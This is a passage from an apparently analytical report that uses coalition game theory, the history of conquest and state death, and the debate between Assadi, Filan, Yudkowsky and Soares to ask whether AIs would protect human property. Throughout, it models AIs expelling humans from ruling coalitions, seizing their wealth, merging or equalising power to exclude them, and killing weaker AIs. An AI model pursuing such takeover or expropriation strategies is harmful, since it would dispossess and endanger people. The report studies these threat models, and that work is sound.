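This reason for sparing a weak party disappears if the strong can make lasting promises to one another. If the rival with 5 could make a binding promise never to attack the rival with 4, the two could safely share what the third had owned. The AIs in this report can make agreements, but an agreement about who holds power could be as hard to enforce as the peace treaty Salib and Goldstein considered.

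### Threats and counterthreats

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) give each state a stock of a single divisible resource. Each state tries to get as much of the resource as possible, and its stock also measures its ability to defeat others. No outside authority enforces agreements. In a 1986 version of their theory, the total is fixed, states can transfer resources to one another, and a coalition with more than half of the total can defeat everyone else. A single state with more than half can destroy all the others, so no state will help another pass that point.

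A threat is a proposal by a winning coalition to redistribute resources so that all its members gain at the expense of outsiders. The target can reply with a counterthreat, a different distribution that another winning coalition could impose and that tempts at least one of the original threateners to change sides. The counterthreat is viable only if the target's new partners need the target. Otherwise they could drop the target and take its resources too.

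The main theorem is that all the states survive exactly when each of them belongs to some minimal winning coalition. If a state belongs to none, any winning coalition that includes it would still win without it, so it would be a null player in the voting models. (If some coalition did need it, removing the members that the coalition could spare would leave a minimal winning coalition that includes the state.) Its partners can therefore always drop it, and none of its counterthreats is viable. A state that does belong to a minimal winning coalition can offer its support to partners who would lose without it.

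### Buying survival

Suppose five states hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The largest state wins with any one partner. The four smaller states also win together, with 180, but they would have at most 140 if any of them left. Every state therefore belongs to a minimal winning coalition.

Suppose the state with 120 and one of the states with 50 plan to destroy a state with 40 and take 20 each. They would end with 140 and 70. The target can instead give the largest state 30 of its 40. The largest state then has 150 instead of 140, and the target survives with 10.

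The gift also ends the danger from everyone else. The other four states now hold a total of 150, so they cannot defeat the largest state. None of them will help it take more, because with more than half of the total it could then destroy its helper. The partner in the original plan could match the gift by letting the largest state have 30 of the captured 40, but it could not safely offer more. If the largest state would lose anything by fighting, it does better by accepting the gift.

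The weak state gives up three quarters of what it has. It can do this only because its 40 is more than the 30 the largest state needs to reach 150, half of the total. A state with 20 could not have closed that gap, and a state with nothing could not have made an offer.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990) model the conflict as a sequence of moves. They conclude that in at least one world, which they admit is abstract, a balance of power ensures every state's sovereignty. Anarchy therefore need not end with a single survivor, though the result does not show how often rivals would reach such a balance.

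### Self-enforcing coalitions

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, start from the possibility that the winners will go on expelling one another. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Expelled players never return. The members of the final ruling group cannot commit to a division of the resource, so they share it in proportion to their power. Each player therefore wants to be in the final group, but wants that group's total power to be as small as possible so that the player's own share is larger.

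To take control of a group X, a coalition Y must satisfy two constraints. The power constraint is

γ(Y) > α × γ(X),

where γ is a coalition's power and α is the fraction needed to win, which is at least ½ and less than 1. The enforcement constraint requires Y to be self-enforcing. No smaller coalition within Y may be both strong enough to expel the other members and self-enforcing itself.

This definition is recursive, so one applies it to the smallest groups first. A single player is self-enforcing because it has nobody to expel. When α is ½, a pair with unequal power is not self-enforcing, because the stronger member can expel the weaker. Once the status of every pair is known, one can apply the same test to groups of three, then to larger groups. If several self-enforcing coalitions could take control, the one with the least total power does so. This is because any two winning coalitions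 have at least one member in common, and the common members prefer the coalition in which they hold a larger share of the power. If no two coalitions have exactly the same power, the procedure produces a single ruling coalition.

When three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two can expel the third, but no pair is self-enforcing because the stronger member would then expel the weaker. For example, the player with 3 refuses to help the player with 4 expel the player with 5, because the player with 4 would expel it next. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason, so all three stay in power and get 25, 33⅓ and 41⅔ per cent of the resource.

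Adding a player with power 10 changes nothing for these three, because they have 12 between them and expel the newcomer. If the newcomer invited two of them to join it against the third, they would refuse, because they know that it is stronger than any two of them combined and would expel them next.

With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest player loses its place instead. The three weaker players have 13 between them and could expel the strongest, but the player with 7 would then be stronger than the other two combined. The players with 4, 7 and 10 can form a stable group because 4 and 7 together exceed 10, and they gain by not sharing with the player who has 2. If that player had 3.5, it and the player with 4 would together be stronger than the player with 7. Those three would then form the ruling group and expel the player with 10.

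Acemoglu and colleagues derive the same ruling groups from a game with explicit moves. At each stage, a randomly chosen member of the current group proposes a smaller one, and the members of the proposed group vote. If those in favour have enough power, the proposed group expels everyone else, and each survivor loses a tiny amount of utility. The game ends when the remaining members decide to keep the group as it is.

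### The tipping condition

Suppose humans with power 0.2 live beside AIs with power 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12.2, so a coalition needs more than 6.1 to win. Any two AIs together have at least 7, while the strongest AI and the humans have only 5.2, so the humans belong to no minimal winning coalition. In the second theory, the three AIs are self-enforcing and expel the humans. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that every society has a level of power below which newcomers never change the ruling group.

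Humans have better prospects between two closely matched rivals. Let the rivals have power a and b, with a the larger, and let the humans have power h. The humans can change the result only if b + h is greater than a, which means that

h > a − b.

If the stronger AI has a power of 5, the weaker AI 4.9 and the humans 0.2, the weaker AI and the humans together have 5.1 and can hold off the stronger AI. If the two AIs destroyed the humans, the stronger AI could then destroy the weaker one, so the weaker AI has a selfish reason to defend the humans. The humans could also use Niou and Ordeshook's method and cede 0.05 to the stronger AI, which would bring it to exactly half the total.

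If the stronger AI has a power of 5, the weaker AI 4 and the humans 0.2, the weaker AI and the humans have only 4.2 together. The stronger AI can destroy them both, so the weaker AI gains nothing by defending the humans.

When h is 0, the condition never holds, because a − b cannot be less than 0. Even equal rivals have no use for an ally without power. Humans with 0.2 between AIs with 5 and 4.9 do have threat power, since they can make either AI worse off by siding with the other, and their protection depends on it.

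With more than two AIs, the theories measure the gap differently. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, there must be some way of dividing the AIs into two opposing sides that lets the humans decide which side is stronger. If the AIs have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the most even division is 3 and 4 against 5, so the humans need more than 2. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory uses the balance after the next expulsion. If the AI with 5 were expelled, humans with 1.5 could restrain the AI with 4 on behalf of the AI with 3, so these three can safely expel it. The humans need only slightly more than 1, the difference between 4 and 3.

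| Power of the AIs | Power of the humans | Can humans tip the present balance? | Ruling group when α is ½ | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.9 | 0.2 | Yes | Everyone | 2% |
| 5, 4 | 0.2 | No | The AI with 5 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.2 | No | The three AIs | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 1.5 | No | Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 | 18% |
| 5, 4.9, 3 | 0.2 | No | Humans and the AIs with 4.9 and 5 | 2% |

In the last row, the two strongest AIs keep the humans and expel the AI with 3, which is fifteen times as strong as the humans. The two AIs need a third member to keep them in balance. Either candidate would do, but the AI with 3 would take about 23 per cent of the resource and the humans only 2 per cent. Weakness can therefore help a party that is just strong enough to keep the others in balance.

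### What the needed party receives

Even when the AIs need the humans, they may take most of what the humans own. If the ruling group in the last row divided the 110 of the running example in proportion to power, the humans would get about 2.2, down from their original 10. Their share is h divided by the group's total power, so it approaches 0 as h does. A completely powerless party would get nothing under this rule, even if the AIs kept it in the group for some other reason.

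Acemoglu and colleagues defend the rule by citing studies of coalition governments, in which each party's share of cabinet posts closely follows its share of seats. A different rule could give far more to a weak party whose support decides who wins. With powers of 5, 4.9 and 0.2, any two players can defeat the third, so each has a Shapley value of one third in a majority vote. The humans' share could be 2 per cent or 33 per cent, depending on whether the winners divide by strength or by how much they need one another's support.

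### How easily the AIs could stop needing humans

Two AIs have power of 5 and 4.9, and the humans have 0.2. If the stronger AI's power grows by slightly more than 2 per cent, it can defeat the other AI and the humans together. The humans also lose their influence over the outcome if both AIs become ten times as powerful. The ratio between the AIs stays the same, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 1, and humans with 0.2 can no longer close it. To stay useful, the humans would have to gain power as fast as the AIs.

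A newcomer can also upset the balance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when α is ½, adding or removing any one member of a self-enforcing coalition leaves a group that is not self-enforcing. The result about removal protects a weak member, because the others know they could not trust one another without it. But a new member can put the weak one at risk. If an AI with power 0.15 joined the AIs with 5 and 4.9, it could balance them as well as the humans do and would claim a smaller share, so the two large AIs would keep it and expel the humans. They might even build such an AI for this purpose.

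The AIs could also stop needing the humans if attacking became harder. Suppose an attacker needs more than 51 per cent of the power in a group. The AI with power 5 has only about 50.5 per cent of the two AIs' combined power, so it cannot expel its rival. The two AIs then form a self-enforcing coalition without the humans, and together they can easily expel them. A reliable defence that protects AIs from one another but does not cover humans would therefore make the humans less safe.

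The AIs could also solve this problem by making their power equal. If the stronger AI hands 0.05 of its power to the weaker, both have 4.95 and neither can expel the other. They can then expel the humans and take half of the resource each, instead of the 49.5 and 48.5 per cent they would have had with the humans included. But they must measure power exactly and keep it equal. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a related result for larger groups, in which the members of a minimal winning coalition redistribute power among themselves to make the coalition stable. They describe this as giving up guns to reassure one's partners.

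### If binding agreements are possible

Acemoglu and colleagues also let players merge permanently into a party before the struggle begins. The winning coalition with the least power then forms a party and rules, whether or not its members could otherwise have trusted one another. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker players merge and expel the strongest.

In the earlier example, three AIs have strengths of 5, 4.9 and 3, and the humans have 0.2. Without binding agreements, the humans rule with the two strongest AIs. If the AIs with 4.9 and 3 can merge, they hold 7.9 of the total of 13.1 and can rule without the humans. The humans were in the ruling coalition only because the AI with 4.9 needed protection from a later betrayal, and a merger protects it better.

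Binding agreements do less harm to humans who can tip the present balance of power. With powers of 5, 4.9 and 0.2, the weaker AI and the humans form the winning coalition with the least total power. The humans' share rises to about 4 per cent if the coalition still divides what it wins in proportion to power and the AI cannot break the agreement after winning. But this requires an AI to bind itself to the humans as firmly as to another AI. If the AIs can bind themselves only to each other, they could agree to share everything and leave the humans with nothing.

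### Weak states between strong ones

Relations among states offer a rough test of these theories, since states also arm themselves, form coalitions and sometimes destroy one another. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

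Close rivals do not reliably protect a weak party between them. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival feared that the other would conquer the buffer and gain strength and a strategic advantage, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone.

The numbers in the tipping condition show how this can happen. If the AI with 4.9 seizes the humans' 0.2 before its rival can react, it has 5.1 and can defeat the AI with 5. If the AI with 5 moves first, it has 5.2 and is safe from that attack. Each AI therefore has a reason to capture the humans' power as well as to defend it, and fear of each other may lead rivals who can't commit themselves to protect a weak party or to seize it first. In both theories, the other players can respond to a plan before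 anyone carries it out, so neither theory includes the advantage of a surprise attack.

Rivals can also avoid the problem by sharing the victim. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it did not regain independence for more than a century. If AIs with power of 3, 4 and 5 divided the humans' 0.2 in proportion to their own power, the balance among them would not change, and none would have reason to object. Korea was closer to a contest with one winner, since Japan annexed it after fighting wars with China and Russia on the peninsula.

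According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death*, buffer states survived only in rare cases, when something limited their neighbours' resources or incentives to attack. This evidence counts against treating rivalry as a general protection, but particular balances may still protect a weak state. The comparison also does not show how often a tipping condition held, because a state can lie between two rivals without being strong enough to decide a war between them.

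Fazal also finds only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' result that extra power can make a player lose its place, but location, alliances and many other things could also weaken the relationship. Almost every state in the data had some ability to fight, and its people could make an occupation difficult, so the finding doesn't show that having no power is safe. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later returned, and Fazal names nationalist resistance, which humans without threat power could not offer, as an important predictor of this.

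The weakest parties in the colonial period may be a closer comparison. Fazal reports that African and Asian countries with commercial treaties but weak diplomatic ties to the colonial powers were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted the powers' embassies and consulates. Leaders of Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab often took their treaties with Britain as recognition of statehood, but Britain never set up diplomatic missions there. Trade alone did not protect these states, and the stronger party decided whom to treat as an equal.

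### Conquest after 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after the Second World War. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported and helped write into the United Nations Charter. She adds that nuclear weapons gave the great powers a reason to avoid war, and that trade let countries get resources without conquest. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, likewise separates explanations based on technology and the economy from those based on norms and institutions.

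Neither formal theory includes a norm or an outside enforcer, so the safety of weak states after 1945 does not confirm that a balance of power protects them. Many small states survived even though they were too weak to change the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. A weak party can therefore be safe without being needed in a coalition, if conquest is unprofitable or a stronger party will punish the conqueror.

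The size of the change is also in dispute. The political scientist Douglas Lemke defines states more broadly, to include state-like bodies that control territory without full recognition. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's *How States Die*, looks only at the developing world. It finds that death became less likely after 1945 for these "territorial contenders", but it does not reproduce the earlier finding for sovereign states. This fits poorly with an explanation based on the norm, which is supposed to govern relations between sovereign states.

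The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, reports that large conquests have declined but small, targeted seizures have persisted. Similarly, in the running example, a rule that stopped AIs from destroying humanity might still let them take humanity's holding of 10 in pieces, each too small to be worth a fight.

Such a rule also depends on continued enforcement. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm against conquest as crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and warns that other powers may be more tempted to conquer if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory and wins recognition for it. States that enforced the norm often did so because they wanted stable borders themselves. Humans could benefit from a similar rule among AIs only if some AIs were strong enough to enforce it and had a reason to extend it to human property.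 For example, they might fear that robbing humans would make their own property less safe.

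## Whether AIs would protect human property to keep their own safe

AIs that own property might leave human property alone because they do not want robbery to become normal. Assadi gives a detailed version of this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post from the winter of 2025–26. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, it does not depend on trade in human labour, so humans could live entirely on rent and dividends. Assadi relies instead on what this report calls the precedent effect, which is the increase in an AI's own risk of being robbed later if it robs humans now.

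### Assadi's argument

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi said that AIs with fairly consistent goals should be able to earn wages, make contracts and hold land, shares or bonds. An AI with savings has something to lose in a revolution. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues similarly that an AI with secure legal ownership of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its computers would find a violent takeover inefficient. But this is an argument against overthrowing the whole legal order, and AIs could rob humans on a smaller scale while leaving every AI's property rights intact.

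The next premise is that the AIs need their property to be secure. Ownership settles who may use what and gives owners a reason to invest, because they can keep the proceeds. Assadi's main evidence is Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories and tried to abolish private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The First World War and the civil war account for some of the damage, but Lenin restored some private property within a few years.

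Assadi doesn't think this need for security depends on human instincts. Many hunter-gatherers expect a good hunter to share the kill, and they ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. Secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people follow because each expects the others to follow it. AIs with values very different from ours could therefore have the same reason to respect it.

The argument also assumes that AIs cannot coordinate perfectly. If they could act as a single agent, they would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi expects them to still face the two obstacles Fearon identified between states: private information and the difficulty of making binding promises.

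Finally, AIs must see the robbery of humans as a sign that they may be next. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whose poem describes not speaking out for the Nazis' earlier victims. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The example shows that persecution can spread beyond its first victims, and that bystanders may not expect this until it has happened.

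Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose wealth, apart from federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because robbing a whole state would destroy trust in property everywhere.

The argument fails if the AIs can switch to another rule and gain more than they lose by switching. Assadi considers three such rules. Under the first, a single superintelligence owns everything. Under the second, only those with superhuman ability to coordinate can own property. The third gives property rights to all AIs and to nobody else.

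### How large the precedent effect must be

In the running example, three AIs hold 33.3 each and the humans hold 10. If the AIs seize the 10 without losses and share it equally, each gains 3.3. Suppose each AI can spend its 3.3 before anyone can take it. An AI then does better by holding back only if the seizure would raise its own risk of losing everything by more than 10 percentage points, since 10 per cent of 33.3 is 3.3. If the AI would lose the 3.3 along with everything else, the threshold falls to 9.1 points.

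The first figure is the human holding divided by the AIs' total wealth, and the second is the same holding divided by everyone's wealth. Both depend heavily on how much the humans own.

| AIs' total wealth | Human holding | Rise in risk that deters seizure, if AIs can spend the loot at once | If they could lose the loot too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | No rise is enough | 91 points |
| 50 | 50 | 100 points | 50 points |
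| 100 | 10 | 10 points | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |

Precedent therefore protects humans best when they own a small part of a large economy. It is almost useless while they own most of the world, because seizing their property would then be worth nearly any risk to the AIs. Humans may still have threat power at that stage, but if they lost it before the AIs had grown rich, neither it nor precedent would protect them.

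The Alaska example belongs near the bottom of the table. Divided among roughly 340 million other Americans, $1 trillion is about $3,000 each. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing a house and savings worth $300,000 would cancel that gain. So Americans can have good reason to spare Alaska even if they think the danger to themselves is small.

The relevant risk is the total over the period an AI cares about. If a seizure added one percentage point of risk every year, the total would pass 10 points in the eleventh year. A patient AI might therefore refrain from the seizure because of a risk that is small in any single year.

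Lost investment is a second cost. AIs that feared robbery might build less, spend more on guards and charge one another more for risky work. If this reduced each AI's wealth by 4 per cent, it would cancel 1.3 of the 3.3 each gained from the seizure. A rise of about 6 percentage points in an AI's risk of total loss would then cancel the rest. If the reduction were 10 per cent, the seizure would leave each AI no better off, even without any added risk.

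However, the second cost depends on the same inference as the first. The Bolsheviks took property from people who grew food and ran factories, which directly reduced production. Output would not fall in that way if humans who live on rent lost their income, so investment would fall only if AIs began to fear for their own property.

### A rule that protects only AIs

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, which compares a future among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect property, so Hanson thinks good laws matter more than whether the robots share human values. Humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves.

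Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, dispute that condition. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs could respect one another's property and take ours without contradiction. They note that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. Humans did not respect the property of dodos, they add, and until fairly recently often did not respect that of people from other cultures.

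This disagreement is about how strongly robbing humans suggests that an AI would also rob other AIs. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its partner is a thief, meaning one that would rob another AI if it could. Suppose also that any thief would rob humans. If AIs that are honest with one another would always rob humans too, then seeing the partner rob humans leaves the chance that it is a thief at 5 per cent. If honest AIs would rob humans half the time, the chance rises to 9.5 per cent. If they would do so only a tenth of the time, it rises to about 34 per cent.

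If thieves always get the chance to steal, the rise reaches 10 points only when honest AIs would rob humans less than about 30 per cent of the time. An expectation that honest AIs will spare humans can sustain itself, because robbing humans then ruins an AI's reputation, which gives honest AIs a reason to spare them. The expectation that everyone will rob humans can also sustain itself, since an AI then loses no trust by robbing them and honest AIs no longer have that reason to spare them.

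Assadi's case is stronger if AIs inherit the first expectation from human law and find it hard to change. AIs would start out in an economy where courts treat human and AI owners alike, and none could be sure that the others would apply a new rule only to the property it was meant to cover. With thousands of different AIs, that doubt could be serious. But the three AIs in the running example can make agreements, so they could announce in advance that taking human property does not count as theft. Each would gain 3.3, and none would learn anything bad about the others.

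Assadi gives two reasons to doubt that AIs would unite against humans. Most ways of dividing the world into groups do not lead to war, and future conflicts could just as easily be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. Assadi also thinks that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from a need to keep threats credible. But Assadi accepts that AIs are more likely to ally against humans if humans deny them rights, because the AIs would then share a grievance. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

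Equal rights remove that grievance, but the 10 can still be gained. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on an internet forum, agrees that many AIs might develop a system of mutual recognition, but argues that they would have no reason to include humans. The essay also suggests that AIs could persuade people to sign their property away in legally binding contracts. That would almost entirely avoid the precedent effect, because an AI too clever to fall for such a contract would have no reason to fear that anyone would use one against it.

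Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city in which mice legally own most of the property and make the main decisions. They predict that the people there would soon hold nearly all the real power. This city belongs in the first row of the table, where the weak party owns most of the wealth. Assadi expects AIs to earn and invest until they own most property themselves, which would move humans towards the last row. The mouse city is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that AIs would leave humans in charge of the world than to the claim that they would leave humans a small pension.

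### A rule that protects only the best coordinators

AIs may be able to trust each other without watching how their partners treat humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were honest, or jointly build a third AI to represent their interests. Humans could not safely join such agreements, because they could not tell an honest design from one built to cheat them.

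If AIs could inspect each other's intentions perfectly, the precedent effect would disappear. An AI would already know whether its partner was a thief, so it would learn nothing new from how the partner treated humans.

Assadi doubts that inspection will work that well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and sharing their weights may not make their behaviour predictable. One party could hide a weakness in a jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. Less sophisticated AIs might not be able to check the design at all. As long as AIs still predict one another's behaviour partly from past behaviour, a robbery can do some harm to the robber's reputation.

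Inspection may also be only partly reliable. Suppose it would reveal a partner's intentions four times out of five. Seeing that partner rob humans would then add information only in the remaining fifth of cases. If the robbery would otherwise have raised the estimated risk by 20 percentage points, the average rise is now 4 points. That is too little to protect a human holding of 10 if the AIs own 100, but enough if they own 1,000.

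Assadi also argues that unequal ability to coordinate does not normally lead to robbery. Amazon uses contracts and software that a beach ice cream seller may never understand, yet Amazon does not rob the seller. In Assadi's view, people who begin in the same property system can take part at whatever level they understand. But a state stronger than both Amazon and the seller enforces the seller's rights, whereas humans would have only the AIs to enforce theirs.

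Filan pressed the comparison with animals, which humans rob and kill without fearing for their own property. Assadi, drawing on an argument by the researcher Katja Grace, answered that we don't trade with ants mainly because they cannot understand an offer. If they could, we might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle does not apply to them.

Assadi's argument is about restraint, whereas the comparison with ants explains a lack of trade. Filan pointed out that animals in a sense understand not wanting to die, and humans kill pigs anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, so humans have nothing to reciprocate. Assadi also argued that most people have never considered that more powerful beings might one day treat them as they treat animals, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming.

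Filan thought that people who work on AI risk were more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most of them were not vegetarian. This is casual evidence, and people may doubt that future AIs would care how humans had treated pigs. Still, it suggests that a party can foresee a stronger successor without feeling bound to set it a good example.

### Strikes and chain reactions

AIs could agree to take property only from owners who do no useful work. Filan raised this as the main objection to the argument that AIs would protect human property for fear of losing their own next. If humans produce nothing and even the weakest AIs still do useful work, the AIs can take the humans' property and reassure all other owners that theirs is safe. Assadi's main answer is that useful AIs may expect to become obsolete themselves, so the rule would threaten them later.

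Filan then imagined AIs that would never become obsolete. They do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent, and humans do none. Assadi argued that robbing the humans could frighten the weaker AIs into something like a general strike, or at least into demanding higher wages. If total output were 100 and the strongest AIs took the humans' 10, they would no longer profit from the robbery once a strike cut the weaker AIs' output from 40 to 30.

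The strongest AIs could respond by killing the weaker ones and running copies of themselves on the captured computers. Filan thought this made conquest more tempting for AIs than for humans, who cannot copy themselves onto conquered land. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could destroy theirs before they were captured. The economy might also still need small, cheap AIs for repetitive work, and the conquerors would then have to build replacements.

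Humans could benefit from the weaker AIs' threat power, but only if the weaker AIs believed their own safety depended on the humans' safety. The strongest AIs would try to undermine that belief, for example by giving the weaker AIs a share of the 10.

A norm that most AIs want to keep can also fail if a few break it. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting an expropriation, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start an expropriation is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

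AIs would have a reason to protect human property. If one AI took the humans' whole 10 and everyone's risk of total loss rose by 3 points, the robber would gain 10 and lose 1, while each of the other two AIs would lose 1 and gain nothing. Those two could punish the robber and return the property to the humans, but they could also punish the robber and keep it, which would restore the rule among AIs and leave the humans with nothing.

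### Players who defend each other's wealth

*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) shows how players can protect one another's property purely out of self-interest. The players hold indivisible units of wealth and can vote in each period to redistribute them. A proposal passes if it gets enough votes and no player with a veto objects. The new division then becomes the starting point for the next period, whereas Baron and Ferejohn's basic model ends when a proposal passes. A player who helps take someone's wealth therefore has to consider how the new division will affect later votes.

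In one example, four players without a veto hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. A fifth player has no units, but has a veto and makes all the proposals. A proposal passes with three of the five votes. The fifth player could propose to take everything from the players with 3 and 4 units and leave the other two alone. If the game ended there, those two would have no reason to refuse. But the two victims would then have nothing left to lose, and in the next period the fifth player could use their votes to take the remaining 3 units. The players with 1 and 2 units foresee this, so they vote against the first proposal.

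The players eventually reach a stable division, such as 3, 3, 3 and 0, with 1 unit for the veto player. Three players who vote together can block any proposal. If one of the three equal owners lost a unit, the other two would also lose wealth in the redistribution that followed, so all three oppose the first loss. The fourth ordinary player also has a vote but ends with nothing.

More generally, suppose there are n players and a proposal needs k votes. A group without veto power then needs

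d = n − k + 1

members to block a proposal. In every stable division, the players without a veto form as many groups of d as they can, everyone within a group has equal wealth, and any players left over have none. Diermeier and colleagues describe these groups as economic classes.

The protection can extend beyond a player's own group. In another example, five players need four votes to change the division. Two ordinary players hold 4 units each, two hold 2 each, and the veto player holds none. If one of the poorer players lost a unit, a later vote could reduce one of the richer players from 4 units to 1, so that richer player has a reason to defend the poorer one. This is the closest the model comes to Assadi's argument, because a richer player protects a poorer one for fear of what would follow.

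However, every player in the model has a vote, while the humans' support would not help a proposal pass. Suppose a player with 10 units and no vote joins five voters whose stable division is 3, 3, 3, 0 and 1, where the last voter has a veto. The veto player can propose to take the 10 units and leave the other voters' wealth unchanged, making the division 3, 3, 3, 0 and 11. The model allows tiny payments to win over voters who are otherwise indifferent. The new division among the voters is still stable, so those who support the robbery have no reason to expect another.

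The same reasoning applies whatever the voteless player owns, so humans added to the model in this way end up with nothing. This result supports Assadi's view that AIs could protect one another without affection or a formal veto. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that this protection might not extend to humans. Humans would benefit only if taking their property upset the balance among the AIs.

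In the model, a formal safeguard for one player can also leave others unprotected. If one of the three players with 3 units gains a veto, that player no longer needs the other two for protection. That player and the existing veto player may then divide all 10 units between them. Similarly, an AI that became able to defend its property alone might stop caring whether anyone else's was safe.

### What conquerors took

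Critics cite conquests as evidence that the strong take what they want, but Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after British rule ended. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico. According to an account Assadi repeats in the interview, the Mongols considered killing the people of conquered China and turning the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

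These conquerors had reasons to spare people that would not apply to humans who produced nothing. The Mongols wanted taxes, and the Spanish found it easier to govern through leaders the population already obeyed. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly argues that a selfish but sufficiently patient superintelligence would take only part of what humans made, because taking more would discourage them from producing. Humans could also flee to a rival AI that took less, or refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless an AI paid in advance. These protections all depend on human output, so they would not help the pure rentiers in Assadi's argument.

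Indian Removal is a harder case for Assadi. By Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted American Indians to adopt modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in partly coerced sales. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government like that of the United States. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as unjust, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and the wars against them became more costly.

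When the US government took land from some American Indians, the precedent alarmed other American Indians, who had something in common with the victims. White Americans did not generally conclude that their own farms would be next. They kept a secure property system for themselves while their government took land from others, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to do. If AIs generalised in the same way, robbing some humans would frighten other humans, but that fear would not harm the AIs.

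Even the policy that Assadi considers economically rational would have taken about 90 per cent of the land. At that rate, humans would keep about a tenth of their property. Jefferson expected efficient farming to make up for the lost land, and humans might likewise live well on less. But a reason for AIs not to take everything protects humans much less than a reason to respect their property does.

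Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost technologies, though scholars dispute how many. British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century. They killed many of the Tasmanians and removed most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where their numbers dwindled. Assadi says the Tasmanians had no central authority for the settlers to negotiate with.

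Assadi thinks humans and AIs will differ from this case because the gap in ability will open gradually, and because the two sides will have long shared a property system by the time the gap is enormous. The Cherokee case casts doubt on whether a shared system would protect the weaker side, since the Cherokees had treaties with the federal government and had adopted many American institutions before they lost their land. Nazi Germany is a stronger counterexample, because German Jews had long lived under the same property law as the people who robbed them. A shared system may discourage robbery, but a majority can still redefine who belongs to it.

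### If one AI needs nobody

The precedent effect requires at least two AIs that need something from each other. A single AI that could defeat everyone and build whatever it needed would not need to reassure anyone. Assadi treats the speed of AI progress as central because an AI that improved itself quickly enough might outpace every rival.

Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research effort makes software four times as efficient. The same chips can then run four times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner, and the result is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each round of improvement produces too little extra research to keep up the pace, and progress slows.

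Assadi reports that r is usually below 1 in fields with reliable measurements, such as soybean yields, but between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. For recent AI research, Assadi gives about even odds that r is above 1, but AI developers were also adding chips and data during that period. In a software explosion, progress would be too fast for anyone to build many new chips, and AIs would have to produce their own data. Assadi therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

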